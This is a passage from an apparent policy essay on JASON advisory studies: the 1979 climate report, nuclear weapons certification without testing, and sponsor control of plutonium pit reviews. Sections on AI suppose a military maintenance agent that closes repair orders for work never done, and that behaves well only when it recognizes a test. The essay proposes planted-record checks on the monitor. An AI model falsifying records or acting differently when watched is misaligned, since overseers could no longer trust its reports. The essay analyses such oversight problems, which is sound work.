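In the spring of 1977, several Jasons who wanted to work on climate met for two days at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald led the study with the physicist Henry Abarbanel. The group worked on it at the 1978 summer session and published it the following April as *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1979).

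According to the report's cover, JASON prepared it for the Department of Energy, and the department's catalog entry, *Long term impact of atmospheric carbon dioxide on climate*, gives a contract number. But Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010) write in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* that the study had no sponsor. The most likely explanation is that the department took on a project that the members had already started.

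The eleven authors weren't complete outsiders, since they included Walter Munk, an oceanographer, and William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Still, they thanked visiting experts "each of whose knowledge of the field far exceeds" their own. One of them, Charles David Keeling, had measured carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii for 20 years and gave them his latest data. They also admitted that, as physicists, they would have been glad to show that biology didn't matter, but three specialists in plants and soils convinced them that it was critical.

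### The JASON Climate Model

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the earth's surface radiates toward space. The Jasons wanted to know how much the surface would warm if the concentration doubled from 332 parts per million, its level at the time.

The most detailed computer models simulated the motion of the atmosphere. The Jasons built a much smaller model that ignored longitude and treated each hemisphere as a strip running from the equator to the pole. At every latitude, the sunlight the surface absorbs has to balance the heat it radiates to space and the heat that winds and ocean currents carry toward the pole.

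Winds and currents only move heat around, so the average warming depends mainly on sunlight and radiation. In the model, doubling carbon dioxide cut the heat escaping to space by just under 4 watts per square meter. The surface absorbed about as much sunlight as before, so it had to warm until it again radiated as much heat as it received. Each degree Celsius of warming added about 1.5 watts per square meter to the heat radiated, which implies a warming of roughly two and a half degrees, close to the 2.4 the Jasons reported.

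The warming at each latitude depended on how much heat moved toward the poles. The Jasons couldn't calculate this flow from basic physics, so they adjusted one number until the edge of the permanent ice in the model was at about 72 degrees latitude, roughly its actual position. When they doubled the carbon dioxide, the equator warmed by 0.7 degrees and the poles by 10 to 12. The poles warmed so much partly because the model's ice edge retreated all the way to the pole, exposing a darker surface that reflects less sunlight than ice.

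The authors knew that their model was crude and didn't deal properly with clouds or with the differences between the two hemispheres. Oscar Rothaus, who wrote the chapter on models of this type, warned that their predictions were "highly suspect" unless someone could show that the adjusted number would stay the same in a different climate. He also thought it unfortunate that such simple models matched present temperatures so well. Better models could hardly improve on the match, so matching present temperatures would be little evidence that they were right.

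The average figure was more reliable because very different methods gave similar results. Two calculations that left out the movement of heat gave 2.8 and 3.8 degrees, and the most detailed computer simulation gave 2.9.

### The projections and what happened

The JASON report projected that the concentration of carbon dioxide would double by 2035 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4.3 percent a year and about half the carbon stayed in the air. Slower growth would delay the doubling to between 2040 and 2060. The table compares the report's main figures with later measurements and with the 2021 assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

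| | JASON, 1979 | Later measurements and estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon from fossil fuels in 2025 | 34 billion metric tons, at 4.3 percent growth | About 10 billion metric tons |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 664 parts per million between 2035 and 2060 | About 425 parts per million in 2025 |
| Average warming from a doubling | 2.4°C | 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C (IPCC) |
| Warming near the poles | Three or four times the average | Three or four times the average in the Arctic, much slower in the Antarctic |
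| Human effect on climate by 2025 | Small compared with past natural variations | About 1.4°C warmer than the late 1800s |

The physics proved much more accurate than the forecast of energy use. The Jasons called 4.3 percent annual growth a probable upper limit, but even their latest date, 2060, assumed that rate until 2000. Emissions have grown by 1 to 2 percent a year since 1978.

The report was too reassuring about the near term. It predicted that the effect would probably still be small in 2025, but the world has already warmed by about as much as the report thought it had cooled during the Little Ice Age, roughly one degree or a little more. An official who read that prediction in 1979 had good reason to put the report aside.

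### More studies

JASON asked for a comprehensive research program and the "continued attention of policy-makers." It proposed no limit on emissions, although it noted that nuclear or solar power would postpone the warming. The report changed little, and secrecy can't explain why, because it was unclassified and its long distribution list included the energy secretary, the White House science adviser, the Pentagon's research chief and the National Coal Association.

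Before JASON's warning, the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations*, which opened a 1977 report on energy and climate, had identified carbon dioxide as the combustion product most likely to disturb the global climate over the next few centuries.

In July 1979 President Carter proposed spending $88 billion on making liquid fuel from coal and shale, to reduce dependence on imported oil. MacDonald argued in the *Washington Post* that subsidizing these synthetic fuels would be a mistake, because they would release more carbon dioxide than the existing mix of fuels. His article caught the attention of Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had recently heard about the carbon dioxide problem from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt.

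Accounts differ on who prompted the next review. Some credit Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, with asking the National Academy of Sciences to check JASON's findings. Nierenberg and his co-authors credit Ribicoff's request to the Academy's president. Press and Ribicoff may both have asked. That summer Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, assembled a small group of specialists and limited it to the question of how well scientists could predict the effect on climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule.

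The group's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, a range that included JASON's estimate of 2.4. Charney's group had looked for overlooked effects that could make the warming negligible and found none, though it thought the oceans might delay the warming by several decades. In a foreword, Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

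In October the White House science office asked for another study, on how far off the problem was, before it had examined Charney's. The following April, Press was angry about a draft report from another White House office that he thought exaggerated the danger. He called it "a serious disservice to the public" to raise widespread concern about something so speculative during a national energy crisis.

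That spring an Academy panel under the economist Thomas Schelling agreed that carbon dioxide would pose very difficult policy questions, but concluded that "we can learn faster than the problem can develop." In June 1980 Congress set up a corporation to promote synthetic fuels, and the same law ordered a comprehensive Academy study of carbon dioxide from those fuels and other sources. JASON delivered its second report on the subject, *The Long Term Impacts of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Levels* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1980), that same month. The Academy's study stalled for most of a year because the White House hadn't released the money. Meanwhile, a separate panel rechecked Charney's work, and the National Research Council published its report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: A Second Assessment*, in 1982.

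William Nierenberg, who co-wrote JASON's warning, chaired the comprehensive study, the Academy's fifth review of the question since 1977. The National Academies' *Changing Climate* (1983) judged warming in the lower half of Charney's range more likely and found that the temperature record didn't yet confirm that carbon dioxide was warming the planet. It advised more research and no immediate change in energy policy. The economist William Nordhaus contributed a better forecast of fuel use than the Jasons had, with carbon dioxide reaching 600 parts per million around 2070.

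### The dispute over the 1983 report

In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused Nierenberg of distorting the 1983 report. They argued that scientists were beginning to agree on the need to limit carbon dioxide, and that he rewrote the summary to play down the physical scientists' concerns and emphasize the economists' views. They suggested that his conservative politics had influenced him.

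Nierenberg and colleagues replied in 2010 using the committee's minutes and letters. Nicolas Nierenberg, the first author, is William's son and so had a personal interest in the answer, but the reply is strong on several points of fact. The Academy picked William Nierenberg for this work a year before Ronald Reagan's election, so his role in Reagan's transition team can't explain the choice. The committee included economists because Congress had asked for a study of economic effects. Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, began drafting the summary, and the committee went over it together. Nierenberg and colleagues also noted that the Environmental Protection Agency had published much more alarming projections two days before the committee's report, but it too saw no possible short-term change in energy policy.

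The younger Nierenberg and his co-authors couldn't find the exact draft that went to outside reviewers or the committee's response to them. One reviewer, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that the whole report gave an impression of "let's cool it." He wanted it to promote nuclear power, but he was right about its tone. Most of the other reviewers thought it balanced. Judging by the surviving record, the committee probably did agree with the report it signed. A group of able scientists who sincerely agree to wait is harder to guard against than a chairman who secretly overrules his colleagues.

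### Why nobody acted

Asking climate specialists to check the result was reasonable, since many of them doubted JASON's "little physics project" and thought its model too simple. But Charney's group checked it within months. Later reviews took up costs, farming and sea level, where the answers were less firm, and each uncertainty became a reason to wait.

Schelling's panel had assumed that research would settle the matter in time, but the IPCC was still giving a range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees in 2013 and narrowed it substantially only in 2021. Waiting for better science might have made sense if the committees had also decided what finding would justify action. They didn't, so officials could treat each new report as a reason to commission another.

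JASON's sponsor, the Energy Department, also had little use for the answer. It was paying for carbon dioxide research while helping to plan a large expansion of synthetic fuels. Ruth Clusen, one of its assistant secretaries, suggested that the fuel program was insignificant because it would add only about 1 percent to the world's emissions in 1990. Her estimate may have been right, but almost any individual project looks insignificant compared with total world emissions.

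### What the advisers could have done differently

The most useful numbers for a decision in 1979 were in a small table in the report's overview. For the same amount of energy, oil released about 2 billion metric tons of carbon and synthetic fuel made from coal released 3 to 4 billion. Replacing oil with synthetic fuel would raise emissions by 50 to 100 percent. That comparison could have gone in the abstract, next to the projected date for carbon dioxide to double. MacDonald made the argument in a newspaper instead, and a senator noticed it.

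The abstract also left out the report's most serious risk. It ended by observing that warming would "not necessarily lead to improved living conditions everywhere." The body of the report explained that the West Antarctic ice sheet could lose a third to a half of its volume in a century, and that melting all of it would raise the sea by five meters. The timescale was very uncertain, and in 1982 another group of experts thought a collapse within 200 years highly unlikely. But an energy secretary who read only the abstract wouldn't have known of the possibility.

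JASON could also have proposed a trigger for action, such as a level of carbon dioxide or a measured warming at which the government would stop subsidizing high-carbon fuels. Officials might have refused, but they would have had to explain why. Even so, a better report probably wouldn't have changed policy during an energy crisis. The synthetic fuels program collapsed in the mid-1980s, mainly because oil became cheap.

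### How far warnings about AI are similar

An adviser who warns a military about losing control of AI today is in a similar position to MacDonald. Few people understand the systems well, and many of those experts disagree about the danger. The worst outcomes may be years away, while the benefits of using the systems are immediate. The offices that buy AI agents have little reason to commission a study of the danger, especially under a Pentagon strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Any one agent, like any one fuel plant, can also look too small to matter.

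In 1979 scientists could calculate the expected warming, but the Jasons acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence yet that rising carbon dioxide was affecting the climate. With AI, officials already have incidents to examine, including those of summer 2026, but nobody has an equation that predicts how often a more capable model will escape its limits. Charney's group could test JASON's answer by comparing models that all used the same well-understood physics of radiation. A second AI panel would have no such shared basis, so it would probably disagree with the first, and a sponsor who wanted to wait could cite either panel to justify the delay.

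A slow review would also matter more for AI than it did for climate change, which unfolds over decades. Nierenberg's committee published its report more than three years after Congress ordered it, and an AI company could replace the model under review several times in that period.

Advisers on AI therefore need agreement on what result will trigger action before the testing starts. At the air base whose maintenance agent closes repair orders for work that no mechanic has done, the panel could ask the commander to accept a rule in advance. Testers would plant 200 false records, and if the monitoring program missed more than ten, the agent would lose its authority to close orders until it passed a new test. The panel should admit that the number ten is a judgment. But the commander could act on the result the same week, without first settling how likely AI is to escape human control.

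## Judging nuclear weapons without explosive tests

A trigger for action is useful only if someone can measure how close a system is to it. JASON's most extensive practice at this kind of measurement is with nuclear weapons. The United States stopped explosive tests in September 1992, so scientists have since had to use other evidence to judge whether a warhead would work. JASON repeatedly reviewed their methods between 1994 and 2009.

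### What replaced the tests

In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted nuclear tests for nine months and restricted later ones. President Clinton extended the halt until negotiators finished a test ban treaty in September 1996, according to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*.

The warheads kept aging. A modern warhead has two stages. In the first stage, called the primary, ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium pit until a chain reaction starts. The heat ignites a little hydrogen gas inside the pit, and neutrons from the burning gas greatly increase the primary's yield, the energy it releases. Physicists call this boosting. The boosted primary then sets off the second stage, which fails if the primary's yield is too low. Over the years the gas decays, and the explosives and metal parts can deteriorate. Factories can't always make replacements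 the way they made the originals.

Congress ordered a program to preserve the country's knowledge of nuclear weapons, and the Energy Department called its plan science-based stockpile stewardship. Engineers would implode mock primaries that couldn't produce a nuclear explosion, photograph them with X-rays and use giant lasers to study matter at extreme temperatures. They would check computer simulations against the results of old tests and take stored weapons apart to look for cracks and corrosion. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2006), the directors of the weapons laboratories had certified every weapon type as safe and reliable each year since 1997.

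The Energy Department asked JASON to review the plan in 1994. In *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, Drell, Callan and colleagues (1994) judged each part by what it would add to scientific understanding, the laboratories' supply of skilled people and confidence in the weapons. They concluded the country needed a strong program to maintain that confidence under a test ban. They backed the largest laser, the National Ignition Facility, and a $37 million addition to an X-ray machine at Los Alamos, but wanted more evidence before anyone spent $400 million on that machine's successor.

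The Jasons also worried about losing experts. Livermore had 14 designers of primaries, down from 23 five years earlier. The Jasons recommended building a national archive of information from all past tests before the people who understood those tests retired. They admitted that nobody could fully anticipate the effects of going ten years without a test.

The Los Alamos Study Group objected in *Stockpile Stewardship* that JASON had endorsed expensive facilities without showing that they were necessary. JASON did praise the laser largely for its value to fusion research and for attracting good scientists, but it also expected the laser to reproduce conditions close to those inside a warhead's second stage.

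### The 1995 study of very small tests

In the summer of 1995, the Clinton administration was divided over whether a treaty should ban every nuclear explosion or allow very small ones, and JASON studied the question. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) examined the evidence for every weapon type that would stay in the arsenal. They drew on more than 1,000 American tests, including about 150 of modern types in the previous 20 years, and considered what a test of each size could add.

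| Yield of the test | What it could show | JASON's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds of TNT (a "hydronuclear" test) | Whether an accidental detonation of the explosives would cause a nuclear yield | No need for it; engineers would first have to alter the primary drastically |
| Up to 100 tons | How fission begins before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and starts to burn | Helpful only if testing never stops |
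| Above 10,000 tons | Whether a repaired weapon works | Possibly necessary if a very serious fault appears |

The strongest argument was for 500-ton tests, which would give some assurance that a factory-built replacement for an aging primary would work. But a few years of such tests couldn't provide assurance about parts made later, so the country would have to keep testing indefinitely. A treaty that permitted this would no longer be a comprehensive ban.

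The Jasons had high confidence in the existing weapons. They concluded that past faults that required nuclear tests to find or fix had come mainly from incomplete design work, and that the laboratories had corrected them. They recommended easy ways to increase the weapons' margins during maintenance, but warned engineers against "improvements" that might make a weapon less reliable. They assumed that the country would build no new designs.

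The government cleared the summary of the JASON study for release on August 4. On August 11, in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) announced that he would seek a treaty banning any nuclear explosion, however small. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that he wanted to end months of bickering inside the administration, and that the decision ended American support for hydronuclear tests. *Inching Toward Global Ban on Nuclear Testing*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, said the report gave him "powerful support." The timing and the press coverage suggest that the study helped to settle the argument, but Clinton had already promised in January to press harder for a ban, so he may have wanted the study's answer before he had it.

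President Clinton's conditions for the test ban treaty resembled the Jasons' advice. The United States would fund stewardship of its weapons, keep its laboratories and its ability to test, and reserve the right to resume testing if a serious fault appeared, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, the International Information Programs' copy of the official fact sheet.

Opponents of the ban pointed out that the JASON study's chair, Sidney Drell, had led a panel in 1990 that reached the opposite conclusion. He still stood by it in 1992, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* The challenge was fair, but the JASON study's assumption that there would be no new designs may partly answer it. The policy against new designs dated only from 1992, and a country that plans new warheads has much more reason to test. Anyone who later cites the 1995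 conclusion has to check whether that policy still holds.

### Margin and uncertainty

The laboratories still needed a consistent way to explain why they trusted a weapon. In *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, Goodwin and Juzaitis proposed one, called quantification of margins and uncertainties, on behalf of Livermore and Los Alamos. Designers list the critical events in an explosion, work out how each could fail, and compare the safety margin at each step with the uncertainty about it. The nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, asked JASON to review the method in 2004.

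*Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) uses a gasoline engine to explain cliffs and gates. A spark either ignites the fuel or doesn't. Above a certain energy, a stronger spark hardly changes the engine's output, but just below that energy the output drops to nothing. The paper calls this drop a cliff and the whole ignition step a gate.

Suppose the fuel needs a spark of at least 20 units and the engine normally supplies 30, so the margin is 10. If the real spark could differ from 30 by about 4, the uncertainty is 4 and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.5. For a warhead, the spark could be the yield of the primary, and the 20-unit threshold would be the lowest yield that sets off the second stage.

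Suppose aging reduces the margin by 0.1 unit a year, and uncertainty grows by 0.05 unit a year because the weapon is moving further from the condition in which engineers tested it. After *t* years the ratio of margin to uncertainty is (10 − 0.1*t*) / (4 + 0.05*t*). These numbers are only an illustration, since the real ones are secret.

| Years | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
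| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |

At a ratio of 1, a primary that falls short by the full uncertainty is at the edge of the cliff. In this example, the ratio reaches 1 after 40 years, when the weapon still has 60 percent of its original margin. An inspector who tracked only the margin and assumed the uncertainty had stayed at 4 would expect this after 60 years, which is 20 years too late.

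Engineers could delay the date when the ratio of margin to uncertainty falls to 1 in two ways. Adding 2 units of margin, perhaps by refilling the boost gas more often, would move the date to about year 53. Research that cut the initial uncertainty from 4 units to 2 would have the same effect. But a change to the weapon can also add uncertainty. If the extra 2 units of margin came with 1 unit of uncertainty, the date would move only to about year 47.

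The ratio needed depends on what the 4 represents. If the spark can never miss by more than 4, any ratio above 1 is enough. If 4 is the standard deviation of a bell curve, about 6 weapons in 1,000 would fall below the threshold at a ratio of 2.5, and about 160 at a ratio of 1. Big misses are much more common in distributions with long tails. With one of these, the Lorentzian, and a half-width of 4, about 120 weapons in 1,000 would fall below the threshold even at a ratio of 2.5.

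Eardley and colleagues wrote that the laboratories had too few data to determine the real distribution. Despite about 1,000 underground tests, the laboratories often had little information on a particular function of a particular weapon, and many tests had measured little more than the total yield. They therefore estimated uncertainty from simulations and expert judgment. The ratio and its danger point also depend on how a report defines margin. Eardley and colleagues usually subtracted the uncertainty before calculating the ratio, which would make the starting ratio in this example 1.5 and the danger point zero.

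They tried to measure expert judgment too. From informal conversations at the laboratories, they guessed that about 24 of nearly 1,200 American tests had surprised the experts, an error rate of 2 percent. They suggested that an independent historian count the surprises properly and publish the figure, to give members of Congress some basis for deciding whether to believe the experts. For comparison, they noted that NASA had once put the risk of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000, and two shuttles had already been lost.

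The Jasons found the method "highly promising" but unfinished. Laboratory managers valued it as a way to decide where to spend money, while some young designers feared an endless search for impossibly precise numbers. Scientists disagreed about whether it was a form of statistics. The Jasons told the laboratories to identify every way a weapon could fail, write an authoritative definition of the method, and put past test failures in a database for training new designers. They also warned that the confidence a president needs isn't a number like the ratio. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, relied on their review in its own 2006 study of the method, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON on Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties*.

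JASON has also used the idea of margin in its work on pits, which it studied in 2006, 2019 and 2026. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines a pit's lifetime as the age at which aging causes an unacceptable loss of margin, so the lifetime differs from one weapon to another.

### Replacing warheads or repairing them

NNSA argued that repairs would eventually undermine confidence because each one left a warhead slightly less like the tested design. In 2004 Congress started a program to develop a replacement (Medalia 2007, *Nuclear Warheads*). Livermore and Los Alamos competed to design it, and NNSA chose Livermore's more cautious design in March 2007, according to Hafemeister. That design's nuclear components had gone through full tests before 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*.

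Congress asked JASON whether the laboratories could certify the new warhead without a test. The Jasons examined the plan and wrote that "certification is not yet assured," the Arms Control Association reported. They did not think that using tested components was enough. *JASON Questions RRW* (Lewis 2007) quotes passages in which they asked for measures of how closely the warhead was connected to the old test data, and for experiments to improve the simulations until the simulations could predict when a device would fail as well as how it would perform.

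NNSA's press release, *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007), presented the same review as good news. The agency wrote that, with more experiments and peer review, the approach could show that the warhead was certifiable. Lewis, an arms control scholar, replied that the Hindenburg would also have been fine with additional enhancements. The agency hadn't invented anything, but it had presented the review's list of missing evidence as an endorsement.

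Two years later a House subcommittee asked JASON to compare replacement with the existing program of repairs. JASON had access to classified design information and reviewed the effects of aging and repairs on each type of warhead. *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) found "no evidence" that accumulated changes had increased the risk to certification, and found that similar repairs could keep the warheads in service for decades with no expected loss of confidence. Kristensen and Oelrich, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, called this an unambiguous rejection of claims by NNSA, the laboratories and the defense secretary. But JASON had also found that some new safety and security features would require more than ordinary repairs, and the analysts expected advocates of new warheads to base their next argument on those features.

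JASON also found that the surveillance program, which looks for faults in stored weapons, was "becoming inadequate." This weakens the main finding a little, because inspectors who examine too few weapons will find less evidence of trouble. The panel also worried that unstable funding and a poor working environment were driving away experts.

NNSA issued a written response on November 19, 2009, the day the subcommittee released the summary. In Collina's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*, the agency's spokesman said the review confirmed how hard it was to add margin and modern safety features to old weapons. He added that some findings gave a different impression when read without the full classified report, a claim outsiders couldn't check. Congressional staff thought he was referring to problems that better surveillance might uncover. Officials also said the next budget would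 include more money for maintaining the stockpile, accepting the recommendation that came with funding.

Thomas Hunter, director of the Sandia laboratory, which is responsible for a warhead's non-nuclear parts, raised a more specific objection. In *Response to Request Regarding JASON Report on Life Extension Options*, Hunter (2010) pointed out that JASON had studied the nuclear package but worded its findings as if they covered the whole warhead. He wrote that aging did reduce confidence in the other components and that Sandia preferred to replace them with modern ones. Sandia would have built the replacements, so it had an interest in the answer, but he was right about the wording. He agreed with JASON about surveillance.

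### What outsiders could check, and what AI systems lack

The Jasons' judgments on warheads depended on evidence that they could examine for themselves. Much of it has no good equivalent for AI systems.

The first advantage in judging warheads was a record of real explosions. AI developers can test a system thousands of times, and no treaty stops them, but the results may not apply to real use. Plutonium behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, while the air base's maintenance agent might behave well only during tests. A thousand clean results would then show only that it could recognize a test. The government also owned the warhead data, whereas an AI company usually owns its test records.

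Known physics helped the Jasons judge how a weapon would behave in conditions that nobody had tested. They knew from it which quantities mattered and roughly where a weapon's performance would drop sharply, although the physics was incomplete. JASON was still examining gaps in it in 2011, and the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON on the Physics of Nuclear Weapons* acknowledged that much remained unknown or imperfectly understood after more than 1,000 tests. AI developers have no comparable theory, even though they can read every number inside their own models.

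This makes the margins method difficult to apply to an AI system. In a test with planted false repair orders, the gap between the number the monitoring program caught and the minimum the commander would accept would be a kind of margin. But testers couldn't put a reliable limit on the uncertainty, because the agent might falsify records in a way that none of the planted examples resembled. Like the engineer whose errors have long tails of unknown length, they wouldn't know how large the error could be.

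The rivalry between Livermore and Los Alamos gave JASON a further check. Both laboratories had people with the clearances and skills to find each other's mistakes, and each reviewed the evidence on pits independently. Their rivalry was limited because both depended on the same agency for money. AI companies compete too, but they normally keep their models' inner workings and training methods from one another, and a company that finds a fault in a competitor's product has a commercial reason to exaggerate it. To get a comparable check, a military customer would have to require outside access in its contracts.

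JASON also had time to build up knowledge of the weapons. Five scientists, including Drell and Douglas Eardley, worked on the 1994, 1995 and 2005 studies. The weapons changed slowly, so what the scientists learned about a warhead in one study was still useful ten years later. Knowledge of a particular AI model goes out of date much faster, so a panel would need access to each new version and to the people who trained it.

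Finally, the Jasons could compare a weapon's expected performance with a stated military requirement. In 2009 they reported that the military had modified some requirements to keep warheads certified, and they attributed this to a better understanding of how the weapons had originally performed, not to aging. Hunter still objected to relaxing requirements to fit existing performance. Reviewers should watch for this because lowering the threshold from 20 to 18 adds 2 units of margin without any change to the weapon. For most military uses of AI, nobody has set a threshold, so officials could still choose one that a system had already met.

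The count of expert errors is the easiest part of this record to copy. Before each test, an AI company could write down what it expects its model to do, and a panel could later publish how often the company was wrong. The count wouldn't measure what the model does when nobody is testing it. But a company that often fails to predict its own test results has little basis for promises to a commander about how the system will behave in war.

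## Who sets the question, who may read the answer and who uses it

A panel can publish a company's record of wrong predictions only if its sponsor agrees. JASON's sponsors write the question, decide who may read the answer and choose which parts to quote, so they can change the effect of the advice without changing its wording. The best public example is the question of how long plutonium pits last, which JASON took up in 2006, 2019 and 2026, each time for NNSA, the agency that wants to build new pits.

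### The sponsor's three powers

A tasking, called a statement of work in JASON's contracts, typically gives the sponsor's reasons for wanting advice, followed by a list of questions. Once the Jasons accept a study, they answer the questions as written, so any assumption in the tasking will probably carry over into the study.

Only a few cleared readers may see classified reports, but unclassified reports can be hard to get too, because many carry a distribution statement on the cover, which can limit who may have a copy. Statement A allows anyone to have a copy. Statement D, on the cover of JASON's 2026 pit summary, limited it to NNSA and its contractors.

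The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The exemption that matters most to advisers covers internal deliberations. Officials need frank advice while they are making decisions, and they would get less of it if it were routinely made public. But nearly everything an advisory panel writes is advice of this kind, so an agency can claim the exemption for almost any JASON report, and the requester then has to appeal or sue.

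The sponsor is also usually the first to describe a report. It can quote a sentence it likes from a document that hardly anyone else has seen, and the scientists who wrote the document may not be free to disclose the context.

### 2006: most types last more than a century

About one plutonium atom in 30,000 decays each year. The decaying atom fires off a particle and recoils, knocking its neighbors out of place. Weapon designers worried that this damage might eventually change the metal's crystal structure and crack it. They also worried that the particles, which turn into helium, might form bubbles and weaken the metal, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*. Either kind of damage could weaken the primary.

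Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a citizens' group critical of the weapons program, asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review by people with the right clearances. He added the requirement to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2004, and the work went to JASON.

The weapons laboratories had spent five years on their own studies and estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to the NNSA announcement that Arms Control Wonk (2006) reprinted. JASON checked their analysis of old nuclear tests, laboratory experiments and computer simulations, and concluded that most types of primary had minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years and that the others had clear remedies.

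The Los Alamos Study Group dates JASON's report to November 28, 2006, and NNSA announced the result the next day. NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) reported JASON's figure accurately. It added that explosives and other parts also age, which was true and helped NNSA's case for replacing warheads. The Federation of American Scientists thought JASON's finding should make a huge difference to the government's plans but predicted that it wouldn't. NNSA chose its design for a replacement warhead about three months after the announcement.

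### 2019: a short letter

In 2018 a Senate appropriations committee told NNSA to hire JASON again. NNSA (2020) later explained to senators that the request was too broad for one summer. The agency, JASON and the committee's staff had therefore agreed on a short update, followed by a full study if they thought it necessary.

The tasking had two questions. The first was whether past and planned research could provide a sound basis for estimating pit lifetimes. The second was whether, "[i]n addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability," there were "prudent actions" that would protect weapons against the uncertainty about aging. This wording treated new production as settled, and politically it nearly was. NNSA had adopted a plan in 2018 to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina (Liang 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging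 Slowly’*), and in 2019 Congress required the capacity to make 80. Neither question was whether aging made new pits necessary, or by when.

The Jasons replied on November 23, 2019, in a letter of about two pages with a secret appendix. They wrote that the laboratories had made important progress in their research but had not given aging enough priority over the previous decade. Current assessments showed no impending problem, but the computer codes behind them might not be valid for older pits, so the laboratories needed to keep experimenting.

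As other precautions, they suggested adjusting the boost gas, which was already under way, and keeping a variety of weapon types so that one fault couldn't disable them all. Changing the explosives was also possible, but risked taking the weapons too far from the tested designs.

They then returned to a point the tasking had assumed and urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible in parallel with the focused program to understand Pu aging", because rebuilding factories and skills would take time. Even in the best case, they expected the stockpile to include some 80-year-old pits by the time production resumed. On JASON's 2006 figures, most pit types would still have had at least 20 years of life left at that age, so they were advising the government to insure against an uncertain risk, without evidence that pits were failing.

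The unclassified part of the letter carried Distribution Statement A, which permits public release. In April 2020 NNSA sent it to a Senate subcommittee with responses from both laboratories. NNSA accepted the findings, including the criticism of its research.

Supporters of pit production benefited most from the letter. Liang reports that it was part of the justification for NNSA's current plans, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico writes that the director of Los Alamos has cited it. The letter gave a scientific endorsement to a plan that NNSA had adopted a year earlier. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that the word "expeditiously" created a sense of urgency in Congress. They add that the Jasons may have meant it as a rebuke to Los Alamos for neglecting its research and its production skills.

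NNSA was also paying for JASON's administration that year, having stepped in to save the group a few weeks before the summer session. There is no evidence that this affected the advice, and the Jasons did criticize NNSA's laboratories. Still, when a panel depends on one sponsor, readers are likely to wonder whether the funding influences its advice.

### 2026: aging slowly

Congress ordered the full study in its energy and water appropriations act for fiscal year 2024. The Jasons did the work in 2025, and their unclassified summary is dated March 25, 2026.

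JASON wrote that tests before 2010 had shown no degradation that mattered to a weapon's performance, partly because some of the displaced atoms settle back into place. Later tests, on plutonium as old as the stockpile and on artificially aged samples, began to show some effects. NNSA responded in 2021 with a ten-year research plan. Results from the first five years showed gradual changes that "do not call into question present weapons performance," and the Jasons concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly."

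They also wrote that NNSA must prioritize subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They still called for "establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" if aging causes problems later, but no longer asked for haste.

The summary gives no new lifetime in years, and the Jasons neither repeated nor withdrew the 2006 figure. They expected the laboratories to have updated estimates of each weapon's margin and uncertainty by fiscal year 2030. They also warned that some statistical analyses of old data were "multivariate, difficult, and risky" and needed rigorous outside review.

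| | 2006 | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the study | Congress, in a defense authorization act | A Senate appropriations committee | Congress, in an appropriations act |
| What JASON examined | The laboratories' estimates of pit lifetimes | Research since 2006, and precautions other than new production | Progress and plans of the aging research |
| Main finding on aging | Most types last more than 100 years | No impending problem, but too little research | Slow aging, with no effect on present performance |
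| What the public received | A summary, which NNSA announced within a day | The letter without its secret appendix | A summary, 135 days after its date |

As the table shows, the three answers are hard to compare because in 2006 the Jasons checked an estimate of how long pits last, while in the later studies they mostly judged whether the research was good enough to produce one. A member of Congress who asked for the latest figure in 2026 would still have to use the one from 2006.

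### How NNSA released the 2026 summary

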